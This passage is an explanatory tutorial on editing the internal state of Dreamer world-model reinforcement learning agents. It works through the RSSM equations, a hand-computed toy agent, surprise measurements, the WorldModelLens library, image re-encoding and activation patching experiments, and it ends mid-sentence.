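# How to edit the internal state of a Dreamer agent, and what the change in its actions means

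## What is inside a Dreamer agent, and where can it be edited?

Dreamer is a family of reinforcement learning agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Dreamer trains a neural network, called the world model, to predict what will happen next, and then does much of its trial and error in those predictions instead of in the environment. Versions of it have learned to control simulated robots, play Atari games and collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft.

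A Dreamer agent chooses its actions using an internal state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has seen before and what it sees now. To find out what drives these choices, researchers can change the numbers and watch whether the choices change too. They can alter the image and let the agent compute its state as usual, or they can write new values directly into the state. The two methods change the computation at different points, and each leaves everything before that point as it was.

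### The parts, and one step of the computation

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer version 3 as three neural networks that learn at the same time. The world model predicts the results of an action, the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and the actor chooses the action. The world model is made up of smaller networks.

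All of them work on a state with two parts. The recurrent state, h, is the memory, which a recurrent network computes from the previous state and action, with no randomness. The stochastic state, z, describes the present moment, and the model samples it from one of two probability distributions. When an image has arrived, the encoder uses it and h to compute a distribution called the posterior. When there is no image, a network called the dynamics predictor uses h alone to compute the prior, which is in effect a forecast of the encoder's output.

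One time step then looks like this, with x for the image, a for the action, t for the time step, and "~" for "is a random draw from":

- Recurrent update: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Posterior, with an image: zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ)
- Prior, without one: zₜ ~ p(z | hₜ)
- Actor: aₜ ~ π(a | hₜ, zₜ)

A world model of this kind is called a recurrent state-space model, or RSSM. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor. Hafner and colleagues split the state into a deterministic part and a random part because a purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a purely random one has trouble remembering anything over many steps. They also forced all information from the image to pass through the draw of z. According to the equations, the image at time t can reach the actor at time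 t only through zₜ. It enters the memory one step later, when zₜ is used to compute hₜ₊₁.

Several other networks take h and z as input, but their outputs don't go to the actor. The decoder turns the state back into an image, the reward head predicts the reward, a similar head predicts whether the episode will continue, and the critic estimates the state's value. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), the paper on version 1, explains that the decoder only provides a learning signal. A decoded image is therefore a convenient way to see what an edit did to the state, but it isn't evidence that the actor responded.

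### A toy agent to compute by hand

The equations are easier to follow with numbers. Imagine an agent that walks up to a junction where a sign points left or right. Its memory h is a single number, positive when the memory leans left and negative when it leans right. Its stochastic state z is +1 if the sign points left and −1 if it points right. The image x is also +1 or −1. With s(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), the logistic function, which squeezes any number into a probability, the agent works as follows:

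- With an image, P(z = +1) = s(2h + 4x)
- Without an image, P(z = +1) = s(2h)
- Next h = 0.8h + 0.2z
- P(go left) = s(2h + z)

When the agent starts at h = −0.5 and x = −1, its memory and image both indicate right. The encoder gives z = +1 a probability of s(−5), or 0.007. If z is −1, the actor goes left with probability s(−2) = 0.12. If z is +1, the two terms in the actor cancel and the probability is s(0) = 0.5. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives P(go left) = 0.12.

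Without the image, the prior gives z = +1 a probability of s(−1), or 0.27, because the memory leans right only mildly. The two possible action probabilities are the same as before, but z = +1 is drawn much more often, so P(go left) rises to 0.22. To affect the toy agent's action, an edit has to change P(go left) from its baseline, which is 0.12 with the image and 0.22 without. The memory changes more slowly than the action does. The next h is either −0.6 or −0.2, depending on z, and fully reversing the memory would take several steps.

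This agent was not trained. Its memory is one number instead of a long vector, and unlike in Dreamer, its previous action does not enter that memory. It can show what the equations imply, but not how strongly a trained actor relies on h or z.

The toy numbers are averages over many draws, but a real experiment often compares one edited run with one unedited run, and two runs can differ by chance alone. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which used version 3, dealt with this by taking the most probable z and the most probable action at every step. This makes runs comparable but discards information. In the toy agent, the most probable z is −1 with or without the image, so P(go left) would be 0.12 both times and the effect of the image would disappear. Averaging over many draws preserves the difference but takes more computation.

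### What changed from version to version

In versions 1 to 3, the recurrent state h is a vector of continuous numbers, but the stochastic state z differs between versions. In version 1, z is Gaussian, meaning that each entry is a real number the model draws from a bell curve. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced version 2, which instead uses a vector of categorical variables, each of which takes one value from a fixed set. Version 3 kept this change.

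This difference matters a lot for editing z. If z is Gaussian, any vector of real numbers is a possible draw, though perhaps an improbable one, so a researcher can nudge z a little in some direction and still have a valid state. A categorical z is a row of choices, and a point halfway between two options is a state that the model never draws and that neither the actor nor the recurrent network was trained on.

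In version 3, the encoder, dynamics predictor and actor each mix 99% of the network's output with 1% of a uniform distribution. Hafner and colleagues did this to prevent zero probabilities, which could make the training loss spike. Each of a variable's K options therefore has a probability of at least 0.01/K, so the model could have drawn any single category that a researcher writes into z. The same mixing means that, with ten discrete actions, the actor gives each action a probability of at least 0.1%. If an edit pushes an action down to that minimum, a stronger edit would produce the same measurement.

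Version 2 computes the memory h with a gated recurrent unit, a standard network that learns how much of its old content to keep. Version 3 divides that unit's recurrent weights into eight blocks and lets the blocks exchange information through an extra input. Editing one block is a natural way to change only part of h, but nothing in the training makes a block correspond to a concept such as "the sign points left".

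Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) replaces the RSSM with a transformer that attends to earlier frames, so it has no h to overwrite.

The original papers use some of the same letters for different things. The version 1 paper uses p for the distribution conditioned on the image and q for the one that is not, which is the reverse of the later papers. The PlaNet paper uses s for only the stochastic part of the state, while the version 3 paper uses it for h and z together.

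### Imagination trains the actor but does not choose its actions

The standard Dreamer agent imagines possible futures only during training. When it acts, it queries the actor directly.

During training, the world model first runs through a stored sequence of images and computes the state at each step. It then generates an imagined rollout from such a state. The actor picks an action, the recurrent network updates h, the dynamics predictor supplies z from the prior, and the cycle repeats without any new image. A rollout is 15 steps long in version 2 and 16 in version 3. The reward head and the critic score the imagined states, and training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that led to high scores.

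To act, the version 1 agent computes the current state from the history of the episode, gets an action from the actor, adds some exploration noise and executes the action, according to Hafner and colleagues. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the 2025 paper, states that version 3 samples actions from the actor "without lookahead planning". PlaNet, which has no actor, instead searches through imagined action sequences at every step.

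Editing the state inside an imagined rollout of a trained Dreamer therefore shows what the model would predict. The agent does not use that rollout when it acts, so the edited prediction cannot be part of the reason for its next move. The actor was trained mostly on states whose z came from the prior, so withholding the image and letting the prior supply z should not give it an unfamiliar kind of input, at least over horizons like those used in training.

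Benfeghoul and colleagues modified version 3 to use imagination at decision time. Before each action, the agent generated short rollouts, used the gradients from those rollouts to adjust h, recomputed z from the new h and the current image, and then queried the actor. This improved performance on the 3D navigation tasks they tried, but results from the modified agent do not show how the standard one chooses actions.

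Training the actor does not change the world model in versions 1 and 2 of Dreamer. In version 1, the gradients of the actor's objective pass back through the imagined steps but update only the actor's weights, and Hafner and colleagues state that the world model stays fixed while the agent learns behaviour. In the version 2 paper, they write that the actor and value gradients do not affect the model's representations.

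The version 3 paper writes the actor's loss as a function of the actor's parameters alone, which suggests the same separation. But in one experiment, Hafner and colleagues stopped "the task-specific reward and value prediction gradients" from shaping the representations, which implies that the critic's gradients do shape them in the standard agent. Other agents built on an RSSM go further. For example, in *Robust Robotic Control from Pixels Using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models*, Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues (2021) train the encoder and RSSM of CoRe, a robot-control agent, directly on the critic's loss.

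The same experiment on version 3 found that performance depends mostly on the training signal from reconstructing the input, and less on the signals from reward and value. The state therefore probably holds a lot of information that helps reconstruct the image but is of no use for choosing an action. An edit could then greatly change the decoded image without affecting the action, or change the action while barely altering the image.

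### The edit points, in causal order

The table follows one time step of an acting agent from memory to action. An edit can affect only what comes after it.

| Where the edit goes in | What can respond at the same step | How it reaches the next step |
|---|---|---|
| hₜ, before the draw of z | prior, posterior, zₜ, actor | through hₜ, zₜ and the action |
| the image xₜ | posterior, zₜ, actor | through zₜ and the action |
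| the probabilities of z | zₜ, actor | through zₜ and the action |
| hₜ or zₜ, after the draw of z | actor | through the edited value and the action |
| only the actor's copy of hₜ or zₜ | actor | through the action |
| the action aₜ | nothing inside the agent | through the action |

The recurrent state h appears twice because the timing of the edit changes the experiment. If a researcher overwrites h before the model draws z, the encoder uses the new h, and z may change. If the researcher overwrites h after the draw, the actor receives the new h with the old z. If a paper says only that it edited the recurrent state, readers can't tell whether the result is a total effect, with z free to respond, or a direct effect, with z held fixed.

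Editing the actor's copy of the state is the most contained state edit. The actor receives a changed value for one decision, while the recurrent network continues with the original. The edit can still change what happens later, because the action is an input to the next h and, in a live environment, also affects the next image. In a recorded episode, the images stay the same whatever action the actor chooses. A comparison of later actions therefore has to specify whether the environment was live or recorded.

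The table omits the decoder, the reward head and the critic because they are side branches. Changing their output in a trained agent does not affect the action, though changing the state changes their output as well as the actor's.

### Surprise

A useful companion measurement is surprise, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior. It compares the distribution over z that the model computed with the image to the one it computed without:

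surprise = KL[ q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ] = Σ q(z) · ln( q(z) / p(z) )

The sum is over the possible values of z, and the unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. If the image adds nothing to what the memory already predicted, the posterior equals the prior and surprise is zero. In the toy agent's starting state, the image raises the probability of z = −1, already the more likely value, from 0.731 in the prior to 0.993 in the posterior. The two terms of the sum are 0.304 and −0.025, so surprise is 0.28 nats.

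Dreamer's training loss includes the same divergence. Minimizing it trains the prior to predict the posterior and keeps the posterior close to what the model can predict. In version 3, Hafner and colleagues switch these loss terms off whenever the divergence is below 1 nat. Training therefore does not push surprise below that level, and a small non-zero value is normal in a trained agent. The 1% uniform mixture also caps surprise. For a single variable with K options, the prior gives each option a probability of at least 0.01/K, so surprise cannot exceed ln(100K).

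The effect of an edit on surprise depends on where the edit is made. Changing the image changes the posterior but not the prior. Changing h changes both, so surprise can rise or fall, and a low value may only mean that h and the image now support the same false conclusion. Overwriting z after the draw changes neither distribution at that step, so surprise stays the same even if the model assigned almost no probability to the inserted z. A researcher has to check the probability of the inserted value itself to detect this.

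Surprise also does not measure how much an observation influences the action. An unexpected background pattern can raise surprise without affecting the actor's output, and a fully expected sign can determine which way the agent turns.

### WorldModelLens

Making these edits requires access to the inside of a running model. Programmers who study language models get this access through shared tools built around hooks. A hook is a small function attached to a named place in the network, where it can read or replace the value passing through. Those tools lack support for actions, environment steps and imagined rollouts. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, an open-source library that adds this support.

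The library has three layers. The bottom layer is an adapter that translates a particular model into a common format. Every adapter must supply four operations: encode an observation, advance the state, create an initial state, and sample z. It may also declare a decoder, a reward head, a continue head, an actor and a critic. The middle layer attaches the hooks, each with a component name and a time step, and stores the values they record. The top layer holds the analyses, which refer to everything by name, so they need no architecture-specific code.

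The main editing operation runs the model with a hook, a function that replaces the value at a chosen place and time. The hook can return zero to remove a component, add random numbers to inject noise, or return a value stored from another run, which is called activation patching. It can act at one step or over a range of steps. Two other operations are specific to world models. One generates an imagined rollout from any chosen state, and the other reruns a recorded trajectory with the edits in place.

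The library scores activation patching with a recovery rate. Take some output m, such as the probability of going left, from a clean run, from a corrupted run, and from the corrupted run with one clean value restored. The score is

(m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

and the library clamps it between 0 and 1. The clamping hides something. A patch that drives the actor in the wrong direction scores 0, as does a patch with no effect at all, and one that overshoots the clean value scores the same 1 as an exact restoration. Anyone using the score on an actor should keep the raw probabilities as well.

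It is not yet clear how well the library works on Dreamer. It has adapters for versions 1 to 3 and for PlaNet, but some of its adapters re-implement an architecture without loading the released weights. Challagundla and colleagues call the software alpha and say their full-scale analysis of Dreamer is in progress. Their one end-to-end demonstration used I-JEPA, a vision model that learns by predicting the representation of hidden parts of an image. I-JEPA takes no actions and has no actor, reward head or decoder.

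The demonstration ranked image patches inside that model in two ways, by how much attention the network paid to each patch and by how much each patch contributed to the prediction according to its gradients. The rankings agreed at most weakly, and in three of the four layers the correlation was indistinguishable from zero, which is a reason not to treat attention as a measure of importance. The demonstration did not test whether overwriting h or z in a Dreamer agent changes its actions. The timing figures also come from I-JEPA and are provisional. Attached but inactive hooks slowed each step by about 12%, and recording every value made each step take almost seven times as long.

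## What does it show when the image is edited and encoded again?

The simplest way to change a Dreamer agent's state is to change the image it receives and let the encoder and recurrent network process the new image as usual, which is called re-encoding. For example, a researcher can repaint a sign to test whether it affects which way the agent turns. Repainting the sign in one frame can give very different results from repainting it in every frame where it appears.

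### Editing a single frame

A single-frame experiment compares two versions of the same moment:

1. Run the agent through a recorded episode up to the chosen step, and save h.
2. Copy the image at that step and edit the pixels of interest.
3. Give the encoder the original image and the saved h, then the edited image and the same h. This produces two posteriors.
4. Draw many values of z from each posterior, pass each one to the actor together with h, and average the action probabilities.
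5. Subtract the original average from the edited one.

Using the same random numbers for both sets of draws removes much of the chance difference between them.

Since the recurrent update does not use the current image, hₜ stays the same and the edit can affect the immediate action only through zₜ. If x′ is the edited image, the change in the probability of an action a is

Σ π(a | hₜ, z) · [ q(z | hₜ, x′ₜ) − q(z | hₜ, xₜ) ]

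where the sum runs over all values of z. The actor's response to each z is the same in both runs, and only the probability of each z differs. The version 1 paper can give the impression that h changes too, because Hafner and colleagues write the entire state as one random variable that depends on the current image. In the RSSM that implements it, only the stochastic part does.

In the toy agent's starting state, h is −0.5, the sign points right (x = −1), and P(go left) is 0.12. Repainting the sign to point left raises the probability of z = +1 from 0.007 to s(3) = 0.95. P(go left) becomes 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.48.

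With h at −0.5, the actor goes left with probability 0.12 or 0.5, depending on z, so no image at this step could raise P(go left) above 0.5. The memory still contains earlier frames in which the sign pointed right. The experiment measures how an agent with that memory responds to one left-pointing image, which understates how much the agent relies on the sign. The result therefore doesn't show that a left-pointing sign merely makes this agent undecided.

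Surprise gives a hint of this conflict. It rises from 0.28 to 1.08 nats, because the edited image contradicts what the memory predicts.

### Editing the whole history

To change the memory as well, the researcher repaints the sign in every frame that shows it and runs the encoder and recurrent network through the whole edited sequence. If the toy agent's memory starts at zero and z follows the sign, three frames of a right-pointing sign bring h to −0.49. Three frames of a left-pointing sign bring it to +0.49. Rounding to 0.5 gives four possible experiments:

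| Sign in past frames | Sign in current frame | h | P(go left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | −0.5 | 0.12 |
| right | left | −0.5 | 0.48 |
| left | right | +0.5 | 0.52 |
| left | left | +0.5 | 0.88 |

Repainting every frame raises P(go left) by 0.76, compared with 0.36 for repainting only the current frame. The past frames contribute 0.40. The two contributions add up exactly only because the toy agent treats left and right symmetrically. In a trained agent, the effect of the current frame will usually depend on what is already in memory, so there may be no unique way to divide the total between the current and past frames.

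Repainting the whole history brings surprise back to 0.28 nats, because the memory and the image match again. Tracking surprise through an edited sequence is therefore an easy way to check the editing. A jump that did not occur in the original run may mean the researcher missed a frame or repainted it badly. The check can miss a mistake repeated in every frame, because the memory may come to predict it.

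### Replaying the actions or choosing them again

The previous action is an input to h in Dreamer, so anyone who edits a history must also decide which actions go with it.

One option is to replay the recorded actions. The two runs then differ only in the edited pixels and reach the same place at the same time, so their action probabilities can be compared directly. But the agent might never have taken those actions if the sign had been different. Its edited memory may combine a left-pointing sign with a walk to the right, a combination that was rare in training.

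The other option is to let the actor choose again at every step. This requires a live environment to produce the images that follow from the new actions. Feeding the model the new actions with the old images would give it a contradictory record, in which the agent turns left and then receives the view from the right. Once the routes diverge, the agent no longer faces the same decision at step 40 in both runs, so it is better to compare which corridor it finally enters.

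An older experiment on other agents shows how much this choice can matter. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) used a simulator that could rewind an episode, change something and let the agent continue. They fixed the random seed, so the original and changed runs were identical up to the change. In one task, a floor tile at the start of a corridor indicated whether the reward was at the left or right end of a junction, and the agent had to use this information after the tile was out of view.

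Déletang and colleagues compared an agent that had recurrent memory with one that didn't. Both reached the correct end in at least 97% of undisturbed runs. When the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite side of the corridor partway along, the agent with memory still succeeded in 99.6% of runs, but the agent without memory succeeded in only 10.7% for one cue and 0.4% for the other. It had been walking along the wall on the side of the reward and using its position as a reminder.

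Suppose someone repaints the starting tile for the agent without memory and replays its recorded actions. At the junction, the images still show the original wall, so the edit appears to have no effect. If the agent instead chooses its own actions in a live environment, the repainted tile sends it along the other wall to the other end. Replay measures how the edited images change the internal state along a fixed route, while letting the agent choose again also includes effects that pass through its own movements. A Dreamer agent has a recurrent memory, but its design doesn't prevent it from also using its position to keep track of what it saw.

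Even in a live environment, repainting the images is different from changing the environment. *Do-JEPA* (2026), a paper on training world models on interventions, draws this distinction for models that learn from images with objects masked out. Masking an object changes the model's input but not what happens in the world. Likewise, if a researcher repaints the sign in the image before it reaches the agent, the reward stays where it was. By changing the maze itself, the researcher can move the sign and the reward together, so the agent's later experience stays consistent.

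### Strengths and limits of image edits

The main strength of re-encoding is that the model computes the new state, so the researcher does not need to know which of hundreds of numbers represent the sign. With a whole-history edit, h and z are consistent with each other because the same computation produced both. The researcher can also add the difference between the original and edited states to other states.

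The researcher controls the pixels but not how the agent interprets them. Mirroring the image of a junction reverses the sign, but also the wall pattern, the shadows and the position of the door. If the agent's action then changes, any of these could be the cause.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) classifies such edits. A distortion, such as blurring, changes pixels without changing the state of the game. A semantics-preserving edit changes the game state but keeps the concept of interest, for example by mirroring a symmetrical scene. A "fat-hand" edit (the term comes from the study of causation) is meant to change one thing but also changes another that matters.

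Atrey and colleagues used this classification to examine saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most affect a network's output. One popular claim is that agents playing the Atari game Breakout learn to aim the ball through a tunnel in the bricks, and a saliency map that was bright around the tunnel seemed to support it. But when they moved and mirrored the bricks inside the game, so that the game itself drew the new image, the bright region did not follow the tunnel. They also surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps, only three of which had more direct experimental support. Their agent was a convolutional network without Dreamer's world model, but the problem of interpreting an image edit is the same.

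Varying the correlated features separately solves this problem. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the type of floor always matched the side of the reward. When the reward was on the left, the agent went left in 99.6% of runs. This fell to 53.6%, close to chance, when the researchers placed the reward independently of the floor, which showed that the agent had been following the floor. Changing the floor and the reward together in an image edit would not have revealed this.

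Edited images may also be unlike anything in the training data. Covering the sign with a grey rectangle removes the sign but adds a shape the network may never have seen. Atrey and colleagues note that a network's output may not be well defined on such images. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) notes that an earlier method, which swapped regions between images, could produce odd results. The paper instead trains a generative model to draw a realistic version of the whole frame. The resulting image looks more natural, but the researcher has less control over which features change.

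Removing pixels is still a common test of explanations. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers remove the pixels or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far performance drops. They also remove non-critical ones and check that performance changes little, because any damaged image might confuse the agent. Both tests should alter a similar number of pixels. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this precaution in Breakout, where one edit recolours the bricks and another recolours the score display and enough of the wall above to match the number of pixels.

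These tests measure the total reward of an episode, which may not reflect a change in a single decision. If both corridors at a junction lead to the goal, an edit can reverse the agent's choice without reducing its reward. Comparing action probabilities would detect the reversal.

Editing the image also cannot produce every belief. In the toy agent, with h at −0.5, the encoder gives z = +1 a probability of either 0.007 or 0.95, because the sign in the image can only point right or left. No image makes the encoder give the two directions equal probability. To study how the actor behaves with that belief, a researcher would have to set the distribution of z by hand.

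### How backgrounds and other distractions enter the state

An image edit can change the state a lot without changing anything relevant to the task. In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) studied how much irrelevant detail DreamerV3 stores. Their modified agent, also called STARWM, uses an attention module to select which parts of the image enter the RSSM.

Zhang and colleagues' test environment, NoisyShape, displays a coloured shape in front of a video frame. The agent's actions change the shape, size and colour, while the position is random at every step. The shape covers about 2% to 20% of the image, and rewards are random noise, so the model gets no signal about what is important. They then trained probes, small networks that predict a property of the scene from h and z together. They did this for states computed from an image and for states reached after 15 imagined steps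 without images.

Version 3 stored the irrelevant details well. The probes could locate the shape accurately, even though its position was unpredictable and had no consequences. In a variant with 20 possible backgrounds, they identified the current one 82.4% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. With STARWM, they did no better than chance.

The information about the background must have been in zₜ. NoisyShape chose the background afresh at each step, and the equations show that the model computes hₜ before the image arrives, so hₜ could not contain that information.

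Details that did matter for predicting the environment suffered. The table gives the accuracy with which probes identified the shape from version 3's state, where guessing would give 25%:

| Scene | From the encoded image | After 15 imagined steps |
|---|---|---|
| fixed position, plain background | 100% | 100% |
| random position, plain background | 99.9% | 67.6% |
| random position, random video frames | 69.4% | 29.0% |
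| random position, video in normal order | 78.0% | 27.0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the image reconstruction loss, which gives large areas of the image more weight than small ones. When they added a second, smaller shape, the probe identified it only 40% of the time, even directly after encoding.

These results limit what an image edit can show about the actor. Repainting the background may change z considerably, but that is not evidence that the background affects the actor's choice of action. Repainting a small sign in a cluttered scene may have no effect because the encoder never captured the sign, and then the experiment can't show how the actor would use it.

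Zhang and colleagues also measured rewards in simulated control tasks. On a walking task, version 3 scored 954 with the normal background, 517 with random video frames and 327 with a video playing in order. They trained separate agents in each condition, so these scores measure how well the agents learned amid distractions, not how a trained agent responds when someone edits its images.

To tell whether the encoder missed an edit or the actor ignored it, researchers can check whether the new information is readable from the state. The result can depend on which representation they read. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tried to recover current task variables from six representations inside version 3, at four checkpoints. Only the posterior's logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, passed at every checkpoint. The sampled z, the most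 probable z, h, and h combined with the sampled z failed at all four. In a follow-up, even 1,024 draws of z did not reliably match the exact logits.

This does not contradict the high accuracies that Zhang and colleagues obtained from h and z, because the two studies probed different quantities. A more flexible probe might also succeed where one has failed. It therefore helps to save the posterior before and after the edit, not just a draw from it. But the actor receives only the draw, so a small change in the logits may rarely affect a single decision.

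### Does an intervention have the same effect in imagination?

After encoding an edited image, a researcher can use the world model to predict what happens next instead of running the environment again. This works only if an intervention has the same consequences in the model as in the environment. Vakalis tested whether this holds for actions rather than images, on world models other than Dreamer.

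Each test began from a real state and applied the same variations in the actions in both the simulator and the model. After five steps, a probe read a task variable, such as the forward speed of the simulated running robot Cheetah, from both resulting states. Vakalis interpreted the imagined result only if the probe could read the variable from real states and detect the real effect of the actions. Otherwise, a poor result might only mean that the probe was bad.

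The results use R², a score that is 1 for a perfect match. For the two effect columns, zero is no better than assuming that the actions had no effect:

| Task and model | Current variable, real states | Effect, real outcome | Effect, imagined outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel, 3 checkpoints | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA, 5 training runs | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
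| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel, 3 training runs | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

LeWorldModel and PreJEPA both predict future image representations instead of pixels. Finger Spin is a task in which a simulated finger spins a hinged object. In all 11 cases, the probe's reading of the imagined outcome was less accurate than the same probe's reading of the real one. The gap varied widely, even between training runs of the same model on the same task. For LeWorldModel on Cheetah, the real effects were also hard to read, with R² no higher than 0.20, so the size of the gap there is less certain than the fact that there was one.

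The failure on Cheetah would be easy to overlook because LeWorldModel's overall change in features pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part that represented speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. PreJEPA shrank the effect towards zero. An imagined future can therefore resemble the real one overall but be wrong about the one variable the researcher wants to study.

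Accurate reward predictions don't guarantee good performance either. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model, on the Cheetah task. Models with larger errors in their imagined task variables tended to earn less reward (rank correlation −0.90), even though all five predicted reward with small, nearly equal errors. The comparison covered only one task and five related models, so the pattern may not hold more generally.

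Vakalis did not test Dreamer's imagined rollouts, and these results don't show that they fail in the same way. The order of the checks still applies to image edits. Before using imagination to predict what repainting a sign will do, a researcher should confirm that the sign's direction can be read from real encoded states, and that changing the sign has a measurable effect in the real environment. The researcher can then compare the imagined effect with the real one.

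## What happens when the recurrent state is changed directly?

Editing images can only produce memories that some sequence of images could produce. To test what the memory contributes to an action, a researcher can write new numbers directly into h. The researcher must decide which numbers to write and what to do about z.

### Choosing the new value

The safest source of a new h is another run of the same model, which makes the edit a case of activation patching. In the terms of *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), the run that supplies the value is the donor and the run that receives it is the recipient. For the agent at the junction, this could work as follows:

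1. Record an episode in which the sign points right. This is the recipient.
2. Repaint the sign in every frame, replay the same actions, and save h at each step. This is the donor.
3. At the junction, replace the recipient's h with the donor's h from the same step.
4. Compute the action probabilities and compare them with those of the unedited recipient.

The action could still change for reasons that have little to do with the sign, because any foreign value might disturb the actor. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a study of language models, includes controls for this that can also be used with Dreamer. One tests whether any donor that looks correct has the same effect, and another tests whether any change at all does. For Dreamer, the researcher could take one donor from a different maze with a left-pointing sign and another from a second run in which the sign also pointed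 right. If the right-pointing donor changes the action as much as the left-pointing one, the sign's direction does not explain the change. The study also counts how often an unpatched run changes its answer when the model samples again.

A researcher can also overwrite selected coordinates instead of copying a whole state, for example by setting ten of them to zero. This requires knowing what the coordinates do. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a different recurrent agent, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where their roles are clear. Its memory has channels laid out like a map of the board, and a high value at a location means that the agent will push a box there in that channel's direction. Dreamer's h is a plain list with no such layout, so the researcher has to search for the relevant coordinates. Setting them to zero can also be hard to interpret, because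 zero means "undecided" in the toy agent but may stand for a particular memory in a trained network. The average over many runs, or a donor's value, is a clearer replacement.

The remaining option is to optimise h. The researcher trains a probe to predict the sign's direction from h, then freezes all weights and changes h in small steps until the probe's output is "left". The researcher can also use the decoder instead of the probe, changing h until the decoded image shows a left-pointing sign.

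This method can satisfy the probe without moving the actor. Suppose the toy agent's memory consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, that always agree in normal runs. The actor reads only h₁, so P(go left) = s(2h₁ + z). The probe reads 0.2h₁ + 0.8h₂, which works perfectly well on normal runs. Both numbers are −0.5, and the researcher wants the probe to report +0.5. With w for the probe's weights, the smallest change to h that achieves this is

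(target − current reading) · w / (w · w)

which gives h₁ = −0.21 and h₂ = +0.68. The probe now reports exactly +0.5. With z at −1, however, P(go left) has only risen from 0.12 to 0.20, whereas copying both numbers from a donor at +0.5 would have raised it to 0.50. Most of the edit went into a number that the actor ignores.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared copying with probe-based editing on trained models, including version 3 of Dreamer, in *RolloutFaith*. They edited the logits of the prior over z and left h unchanged, so their results concern how to choose a new value, not what happens when h changes. They scored predicted images rather than actions. The table gives the improvement in percentage points over the unedited prediction at the edited step. Each task has its own accuracy measure, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

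| Task | Inverting a probe | Copying the matched value |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter, a survival game | +0.28 | +2.71 |
| Cartpole, balancing a pole | −0.16 | +0.52 |
| CoinRun, a platform game | +0.03 | +1.06 |

Copying did better than the probe-based edits on all three tasks, but it had two advantages. The copied value came from the real image at that moment, and Yao and colleagues limited the size of only the probe-based edits. Other edits can do better than copying, since on Cartpole an editor trained to improve the predicted image gained 2.57 points.

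A successful edit should also change only what was intended. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires this of one-off edits to a recurrent state of 192 numbers. The edited model has to produce the intended future, preserve what should not change, stay physically valid and respond specifically to the requested edit. In the junction example, one could check that a probe for the agent's position gives the same reading before and after the memory of the sign is edited.

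### Which values could the network have produced?

For each coordinate of h, the gated recurrent unit in versions 2 and 3 computes a candidate value c and an update gate u, and mixes the candidate with the old value:

new h = u · c + (1 − u) · old h

A logistic function keeps u between 0 and 1, so the new value lies between the old value and the candidate c. A hyperbolic tangent keeps c between −1 and 1, so a coordinate that starts in that range stays there. The toy memory follows the same rule, with u fixed at 0.2 and z as the candidate.

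A researcher can still write 1.5 into the toy memory. With z at −1, the actor then goes left with probability s(2) = 0.88. That looks like an ordinary output, but no real memory could give a probability above s(1) = 0.73 with this z. The experiment would measure the actor's response to a memory that the agent can't have. Optimising h without a limit, or adding a difference vector to it, can cause the same problem.

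A value inside the range may still be unreachable in one step. If a coordinate is at 0.9 and the gate is at 0.1, the next value must lie between 0.71 and 0.91. Reaching −0.9 in one step would take a gate of about 0.95. The toy agent needs five steps with z = +1 to get from −0.5 to +0.5. Setting such a value directly is usually acceptable in an experiment, because the agent could have arrived at it through a different history.

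Combinations of values are harder to judge. In the two-number memory above, −0.21 and +0.68 are both ordinary values, but no normal run contains them together. The software library WorldModelLens includes a measure that can detect this, the Mahalanobis distance. Challagundla and colleagues define it as

d(v) = √( (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ) )

where v is the state under test, μ is the average of many normal states, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Take two coordinates with mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 and correlation 0.9. The state (0.5, 0.5) has a distance of 1.0, and the state (0.5, −0.5) has a distance of 4.5, though every number in both is one standard deviation from its mean.

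The distance is reliable only if normal states form a single cluster around their average. If h has one cluster for "left" and another for "right", the point halfway between them has a distance of zero, even if the agent never visits it. Comparing the edited state with its nearest neighbours among recorded states would detect this.

### Keeping z, or drawing it again

Once h has a new value, the old z may no longer fit it. The researcher can keep the old z, draw a new one from the posterior given the unchanged image, or draw a new one from the prior.

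In the toy agent, suppose the researcher changes h from −0.5 to +0.5 while the sign in the image still points right:

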